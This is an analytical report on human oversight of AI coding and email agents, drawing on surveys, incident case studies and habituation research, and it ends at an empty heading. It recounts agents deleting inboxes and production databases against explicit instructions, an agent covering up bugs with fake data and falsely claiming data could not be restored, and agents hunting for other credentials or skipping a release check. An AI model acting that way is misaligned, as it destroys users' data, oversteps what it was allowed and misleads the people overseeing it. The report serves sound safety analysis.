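Security leaders help decide which software their colleagues may use, but many report using unapproved AI tools themselves. UpGuard (2025) commissioned a survey of 542 security leaders at companies with more than 200 employees in North America, the Asia-Pacific region and India. According to its press release, 90% use unapproved AI tools at work and 68% "admit to incorporating unauthorized AI into their daily workflows". The first figure may cover any use and the second only daily use, but the headline gives the 68% without mentioning daily use, and the release doesn't quote the survey questions. Among chief information security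 officers, the executives in charge of a company's security, 69% reported daily use.

In a separate UpGuard survey of 1,020 employees in the United States and Britain, about eight in ten used unapproved AI. According to UpGuard's release, such use rises with seniority. In CIO Dive's summary of the findings, executives had the highest rate of regular use, but mid-level managers and junior employees had the highest rates of use overall. Seniority may affect how often people use unapproved AI more than whether they use it at all. In another survey, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved AI tools at work.

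These answers cover very different risks. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email and someone who pastes in customer records would both count as users of unapproved AI. The published results also lack a figure for other unapproved software. Employees were signing up for file-sharing and messaging services without permission long before ChatGPT, and security leaders may have done so too. The surveys show that many of the people responsible for the rules on AI break them, but not whether those people are stricter about other software.

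UpGuard found in a survey that employees with AI safety training used unapproved tools most often. Its head of research concluded that training increases such use, but the survey can't establish that, because employers may train the people who already use AI most, and enthusiasts may be more likely to sign up for training.

### Is this an old habit?

People gave software and each other too much access long before coding agents existed. Many employees have administrator rights they rarely need, browser extensions can often read every page their users visit, and people grant phone apps permissions and forget about them. If professionals are merely extending this habit to AI tools, agents should have about as much unnecessary access as comparable people and programs, but they should have more if professionals are especially lenient towards AI.

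There is good evidence that excess access is widespread. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 2.4 million people used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells authorisation software, and some permissions are needed only once a year, but even allowing for that, 4% leaves a lot of excess. In a November 2025 survey for CyberArk, which also sells access controls, 91% of 500 US workers in technical roles said that at least half of their privileged access was always on, rather than granted when needed.

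Some alarming figures about AI look more ordinary against that background. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of organisations give agents least-privilege access. The figure comes from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the vendor Cequence Security and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Judging by Oso's data, few organisations give their employees least-privilege access either.

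Other technologies also create pressure to cut corners. For the *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) by Delinea, another seller of access controls, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries who were using or piloting AI. 74% said that access controls caused moderate or high friction when they deployed AI agents, compared with 79% for setting up cloud infrastructure and 75% for giving access to outside suppliers. Chris Hughes, a security specialist quoted in the report, says that "every new tech paradigm we give a security hall pass". Delinea cites cloud computing and employees' personal devices as earlier examples.

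The old habit of granting too much access probably explains much of the excess, since agents often work through accounts that already had too much. It doesn't easily explain Teleport's finding that AI systems get more access than a person would for the same task, or SailPoint's finding that their access goes through fewer checks. Those findings suggest some extra leniency towards AI, but they rest on the opinions of people surveyed by companies that sell products to fix the problem. CyberArk's survey, as Oso reports it, found that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. The most useful missing figure is how many of the rest are stricter with agents and how many are looser.

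Even when AI tools are held to the same access standard as other software, the risk may differ. Suppose an accountant has had the right to delete invoices for years but has never used it, because her job doesn't involve deleting anything. If she gives an agent her login and asks it to tidy up the duplicates, the agent may well use that right on the first day.

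## What went wrong when experienced people were in charge?

Between July 2025 and February 2026, AI agents used access they didn't need to delete a safety researcher's emails and two production databases, and the Financial Times's sources blamed another agent for an interruption at Amazon. Most of the people in charge were experienced, though not always in the work they gave the agents.

### Summer Yue's inbox

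Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the posts in which she described losing control of her agent in February 2026. She was running OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, on a Mac mini and had given it enough access to her email to delete messages.

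Yue had tried the agent for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had worked well. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

Reports of the damage differ. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* put the loss at hundreds of emails, though the OECD's summary is AI-generated. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue's quoted posts give no number, and it is unclear whether she got the emails back.

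Yue traced the failure to compaction, which is how OpenClaw shortens a long conversation. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long job, the user's messages and everything the agent has read gradually fill that window. According to an early version of OpenClaw's documentation, *Context Window & Compaction*, the program then replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary and keeps the recent messages unchanged.

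Yue gave her instruction before the agent had read much of the inbox, so it was in the older part of the conversation by the time the emails filled the context window. Yue says that compaction lost it. The summary that the model then worked from presumably still described the job of clearing the inbox but left out the condition that the agent had to ask first and wait.

This doesn't fully explain why the agent went from suggesting deletions to making them. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. She said she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked out what happened.

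OpenClaw now does more to protect instructions. According to its current documentation, *Compaction*, it keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions and reserves part of the summariser's input for the user's older messages. Some of these protections may be newer than the incident. But if a summary keeps failing its quality checks, or the required facts don't fit, OpenClaw falls back on a method the documentation calls "deliberately lossy", and pending requests can still drop out.

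The setup lacked an ordinary safeguard, least privilege. Yue's only limit on deletion was a sentence in the conversation, where the model could lose it. If the agent's login had let it read and label messages but not delete them, that limit would have held no matter how often OpenClaw compacted the conversation.

Yue had tested the agent for weeks on the toy inbox, which is more than many people would do before installing an email program. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trials never tested the part that failed. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. That sounds like complacency, although she did have real evidence that the agent worked on small inboxes.

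### Alexey Grigorev's database

Three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev lost the database mentioned at the start of this report. Grigorev began his career as a Java developer and founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. He also teaches Terraform, the tool that deleted his database. Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. Its `destroy` command deletes all the infrastructure listed in that file.

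Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform with access to his live systems, in a mode that skips permission prompts. In Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the agent had advised him to set up the new website as a separate Terraform project. He put it in the same project as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, according to his own account on alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

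He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create about a hundred items, when he expected five or six. The agent had started creating them before he noticed. He stopped it, told it to delete only the duplicates, and went to fetch the old state file.

The agent then unpacked that file into the working folder without Grigorev noticing, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform. When the agent proposed running `destroy` because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one, Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, had kept a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored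 it about 24 hours later.

Several safeguards were missing, some since before Grigorev began using the agent. He ran the platform alone and had long kept development and production in one Terraform project because he saw no point in separating them. He had never fully tested his backups and didn't know that deleting the database would delete them too. He could have done the same damage himself by mistyping a command.

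Using an agent did change how closely Grigorev watched. He said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run `destroy`, "because I know exactly what that does". Few others involved in these incidents have directly compared their standard for an agent with their standard for themselves. He was guessing about what he would have done, but the guess is believable because he could hardly have unpacked the file himself without knowing where it went. He wrote that the incident was his fault and that he had relied too much on the agent. He also told Rootly that he was still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

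### Jason Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin was senior but not a skilled engineer. He founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and invests in start-ups. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours "vibe coding" an application with Replit's agent, which means he described the software he wanted in ordinary language and left the agent to write it.

Replit used a single database for both development and the live application, so the agent could change live data while it was still building the application. The account on SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, calls this the biggest problem. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

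The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He believed it at first but later recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, so he could have checked the claim there.

Development and production needed separate databases, and the freeze needed software to enforce it. Like Yue's instruction to wait, the freeze was only stated in a conversation. SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Replit then began separating the two databases automatically.

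TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on July 17, the day before he posted about the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. So he hadn't been lulled by a run of good results. Few companies would leave a contractor in charge of live data after catching them covering up bugs that way. But by his account, Replit gave him no way to keep using the agent while cutting off its access to the database, so cutting it off would have meant stopping work on a project he had called "addictive".

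Lemkin mostly blames the platform. SaaStr accepts fault on one point, that its team never imagined the databases would be the same. Lemkin told Fortune that what he knows now would not have prevented the deletion, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim about it.

### The interruptions at Amazon

News reports have linked AI tools to two sets of failures at Amazon, one in its cloud business and one in its online store. Amazon disputes much of the reporting on both. The engineers involved are anonymous, and nobody has published how experienced they were.

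In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was disrupted. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. PC Gamer relays the newspaper's sources as saying that the agent was left to fix an issue without intervention and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. One source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

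Amazon attributes the event to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. In statements quoted by The Decoder, Amazon also says that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. GeekWire notes that stories about AI-caused outages are especially unwelcome for Amazon because it sells such tools to its customers.

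The two versions differ more over blame than over what happened. If Amazon is right, someone had wider access than they should have had while using an AI tool, which is a failure of least privilege. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person's approval had presumably been optional in at least some cases. Amazon is right that any tool, or an engineer typing commands, could have misused the same permissions. Its account gives no reason to think the engineer would have been stricter with a conventional script.

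*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents at Amazon's online store within a week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before a staff meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had written that safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established.

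Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, since the advice came from an AI tool. An engineer who read the wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but the tool may have removed the chance to notice that the page was old.

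Two safeguards seem to have been missing in that case. Nobody caught the bad advice in time, and Amazon says its systems let the error spread further than it should have. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company denied reports that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common at Amazon, it matters more than either set of outages, but the claim is one person's impression.

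### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic's employees have had trouble with agents too. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes incidents from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a codebase). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the employee may have wanted to remove only local copies. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database.

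Other entries show agents getting around obstacles. After a login failed, one agent searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. When a check blocked a software release, another agent retried with an option that skipped the check. One employee asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

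In several of these cases, the agent had access to more than the task needed. An agent can't upload a token it can't read, for example. Anthropic doesn't record what permission settings the employees had chosen, how senior they were, or how much damage resulted. The employees' own explanations aren't public either. The company attributes the three main examples to the model being "overeager", meaning it took initiative the user hadn't intended.

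Some safeguards worked. To test its new system, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So at least some employees read their permission prompts and stopped the agent in time. We can't estimate how often agents misbehave from these cases, because Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it searched.

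### Which safeguards were missing?

The table compares the cases. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the matter.

| Incident | Access limited to the task | Test and live systems separate | Enforced approval before the action | Agent's statements checked | Way to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue, February 2026 | Missing | Present, but the test inbox was too small | Missing, requested only in words | Not relevant | Unknown |
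| Grigorev, February 2026 | Missing | Missing | Switched off | Missing | Failed, but AWS had a copy |
| Lemkin, July 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing, requested only in words | Missing at first | Present |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Missing | Unknown | Apparently missing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon shop, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Missing | Unknown |
| Anthropic's log | Missing in some cases | Unknown | Worked in some cases | Unknown | Unknown |

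The most common gap in these incidents is too much access. The people named here lost data because an agent could take a destructive action directly on something important, not because they had approved a faulty pull request. The incidents therefore fit the evidence on permissions better than the worry that professionals approve AI-written code without careful review.

Yue and Lemkin both gave the agent an explicit order and treated that order as a safeguard. A manager can usually trust a competent employee to obey an order not to touch the live database. Programmers don't normally protect a database from a conventional program by writing "do not delete" in a comment, because they know comments don't affect what the program does. An agent's replies can make it seem more like an employee than a program, so people may rely on instructions where they would otherwise have set a permission.

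People's explanations also depend on their role in the incident. Yue and Grigorev blamed themselves. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, lost its production database to an agent in April 2026. He blamed "systemic failures" at the companies that supplied his AI and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The agent had been working in a test environment, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the data has since been restored. Amazon, which sells AI tools, blamed a user's permissions. Anthropic blamed its model's overeagerness in an article introducing a feature designed to catch that behavior.

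These explanations can all be true at once, because a model's mistake only becomes a disaster if somebody has left the model able to do that much damage. But they are poor evidence of what people were thinking beforehand. Someone who has just lost a database will easily remember having been overconfident, but might have remembered the same decision as sensible if nothing had gone wrong.

### What the cases can prove

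One case is enough to show that expertise doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. Yue works on AI alignment, and Grigorev teaches the tool that deleted his database. The better-documented cases also show how a safeguard can fail, which is useful to anyone who relies on the same one. Yue's experience, for example, shows that an instruction given at the start of a long session may be lost by the end.

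These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because there is no count of the sessions in which similar access did no harm. Ten lost databases would be much more alarming in ten thousand agent sessions than in ten million. The cases also can't show that experienced people are more careless than beginners, because a beginner who loses an inbox rarely makes the news.

Yue's story spread because of who she is. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her post had close to 10 million views and came up on the main stage of a technology conference in Barcelona. The speaker, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, called her "the head of safety for Meta", a more senior position than the one she holds. Companies, on the other hand, have good reason to keep quiet about their failures, so published cases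 could make the problem look either bigger or smaller than it is.

Only Grigorev's case offers much evidence that someone applied a weaker standard to AI than to other work, and even there some of the weaknesses predated the agent. Lemkin tolerated an agent that had faked data, which is some evidence of the same thing. Yue tested her agent for weeks, and there is no record of how she treats other email software. Amazon might have given any tool the same permissions.

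Large systems also fail when AI isn't involved. The November 2026 failures at Microsoft and in US aviation had no reported link to AI. Most large companies now use AI somewhere, which makes it easy to suspect after any outage. A claim that AI caused a failure therefore needs evidence about the specific change or command responsible.

### Surveys that link outages to AI code

In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies that develop critical software, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the past six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies believe that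 AI code breaks things.

Even if every answer is accurate, the 81% doesn't show that AI code is worse than human code. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code, and AI-written and human-written changes are equally likely to cause an outage. If the company has two outages in six months, there is a 75% chance that at least one comes from AI-written code. With three outages, the chance is 87.5%. We would therefore expect a figure of around 81% from companies with two or three outages each, even if AI made no difference to quality. The survey's wording is also broader, since an outage can be "linked to" the use of AI tools without being caused by AI-written code.

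The figure most relevant to checking is that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it. This is the leaders' estimate of what their teams understand, and full understanding is a high standard for a large codebase. Many of these companies maintain old systems whose developers left years ago, so some of their human-written code probably also runs in production without anyone fully understanding it. Stokel-Walker's article gives no figure for that code.

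## Does vigilance fall after repeated success?

Summer Yue said that weeks of success with a test inbox had made her overconfident, and research on older kinds of automation makes that plausible. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that other tasks compete with the automated system for people's attention. If the system has worked well for weeks, people can look at it less and less without anything going wrong, so they are probably looking at something else when a rare failure comes.

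Coding agents almost guarantee these conditions, since much of their appeal is that developers can do other work while the agent runs. If the agent is reliable, some of the reduced checking is justified. To demonstrate complacency, researchers therefore have to show both that people check less and that the agent still fails often or badly enough for the lost checking to matter. Most of the studies below show only that people check less.

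Permission prompts also cause habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. Complacency depends on believing that the agent is usually right, but even a developer who distrusts the agent can become habituated and barely notice a prompt after seeing many like it.

### Why a better agent can be harder to supervise

Suppose a developer approves 100 commands a day. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, the developer sees one on most days and has a good reason to keep reading each command. If a better model cuts the rate to one in 10,000, the developer sees one about every five months. Each command takes as long to read as before, but reading it almost never catches a dangerous one.

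The developer also gets less practice at catching failures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that people become worse at catching a system's failures as those failures become rarer. The remaining failures may also be subtler, because the model's makers will probably have fixed the obvious ones first.

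A more reliable agent can do less damage even if its user becomes less vigilant. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000, and its user catches half of them, so 50 get through. A better agent proposes only ten out of the same number, and its user, who now barely reads the commands, catches one. Nine get through, a drop of more than four-fifths. The loss of vigilance matters most when someone is relying on the check, for example when a company lets an agent access its production database because an engineer approves every command.

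### Dangerous commands that testers approved

Anthropic has published the largest experiment on this question. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

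Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the command or how many testers had reached 50 prompts. People who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start, which would exaggerate the fall.

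Repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command.

Others may have had no reason to care, because they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment and losing a folder would not have harmed them. Engineers whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, though they might also have a deadline. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that engineers stop at work. The experiment also did not compare AI tools with other software. People click through installers and cookie notices too, and Anthropic's testers might have approved a dangerous command from a conventional program just as readily.

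The company ran the study to support its switch to auto mode. The model that checks commands in that mode blocked 89% of the same planted commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the model's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

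An earlier version of the checker did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A planted command is probably easier for a checker to catch, because nothing the user said could seem to authorise it. With only 52 cases, though, the difference between 17% and 11% could easily be chance.

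Anthropic also has some evidence from work with real stakes. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. Even so, manual approval evidently failed to prevent a good deal of harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems, although it has just reported that people rarely catch a dangerous command.

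### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. The company concludes that many users approve by reflex. But users who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly every command were safe. For example, if an agent went wrong once in a thousand commands, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

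Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. General deference to AI therefore doesn't explain why the same users approve nearly every prompt.

Plans are easier to judge than commands because they describe in ordinary language what the agent means to do, and the developer knows whether that is what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, whereas plans and previews of edits give the user far more information. Developers also routinely reject plans while working out what to build. Someone who wants a different design will turn down a safe plan, but has much less reason to turn down a safe command. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much less attention people pay to prompts.

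People also approve bad actions when they haven't had time to get tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an AI assistant through only 18 actions in a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing their travel plans. Some participants approved or denied each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for the 113 participants. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped what the assistant should have done, and the standing rules blocked fewer such actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask".

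Eighteen decisions are few compared with the dozens or hundreds a Claude Code user can face in a day. Habituation from earlier software may have contributed, but many participants probably looked at the request and didn't see what was wrong with it. Shell commands are even harder to read than the travel assistant's requests.

### Reviewers who see agents' code for months

Code review is slower and more deliberate than clicking on a prompt, so a decline in vigilance there would be more surprising. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They divided the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. The table compares the first group with the last.

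| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. The table may overstate how much individual reviewers changed, because the busiest reviewers could make up much of the latest group. When Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, they found that the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

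Approval of human code fell while approval of agents' code rose. In January 2025, reviewers in the same repositories approved 37.8% of human pull requests and 30.7% of agents'. By June, they approved 29.1% of human pull requests, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. If reviewers had become more lenient about all code, both rates should have risen.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or repeated good experiences may have led them to inspect less. They favour the third, with workload contributing. But they had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved.

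The four agents that Yu and colleagues analysed separately were all updated during 2025, so the agents may well have improved. To test this, Yu and colleagues examined whether a reviewer's approvals followed the calendar date or the number of reviews that person had done. The number of reviews mattered more, which seems to count against better models as the cause. But the two rise together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating their effects. Yu and colleagues also found that the typical size of agents' pull requests hadn't changed, which makes it less likely that the later ones were easier but doesn't show whether they were better.

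Their main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They reason that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments mostly record problems the reviewer found, so if the code had fewer problems, a reviewer who still read every line would also approve more and comment less. The pattern therefore fits better code about as well as it fits less careful reading.

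Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents. Duma and colleagues found that humans in these reviews are often steering the agent, which suggests that many reviewers helped shape the request. With practice, they may have learned which jobs to give the agent and how to describe them, and so received better code from the same model. This would produce the rise that Yu and colleagues found, which followed experience rather than the date, even if reviewers stayed as vigilant as before.

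The evidence on workload is mixed. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is presumably waiting, so the increase suggests a longer queue rather than slower reading. But reviews that took longer were not detectably more likely to end in approval, and a backlog alone doesn't explain why approval of human code fell.

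That fall is the best evidence of an effect specific to agents, but it has other possible causes. If agents took over the routine jobs, the remaining human pull requests would have been harder and more contentious. People may also have submitted some AI-written code under their own names, so that it was counted as human. Yu and colleagues could not compare how the same reviewers' treatment of the two kinds of code changed, because too few reviewers had enough data in both periods.

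The study shows that people approved more of the agents' code and wrote less about it as they gained experience, but it can't show whether they missed more faults. Someone could find out by comparing how often the code that reviewers approved early on needed fixing with how often the code the same reviewers approved later did.

### Complacency or a different way of supervising?

Tool experience also goes with less approval by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20% of them, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, users also interrupted the agent more. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the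 median turn is about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A manager who stops approving every email a new employee sends, but still reads some and occasionally corrects one, is still supervising.

The figures don't show how individuals changed. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the difference may reflect how long users took to change the setting.

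The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users are paying closer attention. It comes partly from users switching to auto-approve. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but with auto-approve on, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The reasons people interrupt matter more. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong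 or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, which would explain some of this. But watching an agent is also a poor way to stop risky commands. A command that deletes a database may do irreversible damage before the developer has understood it, whereas a permission prompt at least comes before the action. Interrupting is much better at limiting wasted effort, since a developer who stops an agent five minutes into building the wrong feature loses only five minutes of work.

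Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who give agents more independence set tighter limits elsewhere, as we would expect if experienced users were replacing one kind of control with another. They compared how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy went with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations, and it clearly went with less in none. People who gave more autonomy also didn't use more safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what agents did, so most had no such record to check afterwards.

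Respondents who read code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The question covered seven kinds of action, so these figures include anyone who often approved web searches without a close look but read every deletion. The shares for single kinds of action ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. The seven kinds included destructive and privileged commands, so at least a fifth of the developers who answered about those commands often approved them without a close look.

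Anthropic's internal figures are the best evidence that intervening less can be sensible. From August to December 2025, its employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent had improved that much, it needed less correction. However, the success rate came from the company's own model, and a task could count as a success even if the agent caused damage along the way.

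On this evidence, experienced users still supervise their agents, but mainly to get the work they wanted. There is much less evidence that this new supervision replaces the protection that approving each command was supposed to give, although the experiment with paid testers suggests that this protection was already weak.

### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation. In the survey, 31.8% also said they supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably, which could be complacency or calibrated trust, depending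 on how reliable the agent was.

These figures are probably underestimates, as Salerno and colleagues note of the first, because people may not notice their attention slipping or may not like to admit it. Still, two-thirds did not report becoming less careful, and many described checking selectively. For example, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. If people really do this, a fall in average vigilance may matter little, because they save their attention for the requests that could do harm.

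Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps they would have been more selective with their own files. But selective checking only works if people notice which requests are dangerous, and someone who is skimming may not. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they skimmed permission requests and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A skimmer who has approved forty `python` commands could easily approve a forty-first that deletes a folder, while believing that they always check deletions.

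Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to keep people alert. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 46 people were in the group that hadn't heard of any, and the survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone less careful. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that reading "horror stories" had made them more careful.

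Time pressure can produce the same behaviour without any change in trust. Another interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against tools that treat repeated approval as a settled preference. Claude Code carries this risk when it offers to add a standing rule after several similar approvals, because a developer who accepts under time pressure may still have the rule months later.

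## Does polished output make people look less closely?

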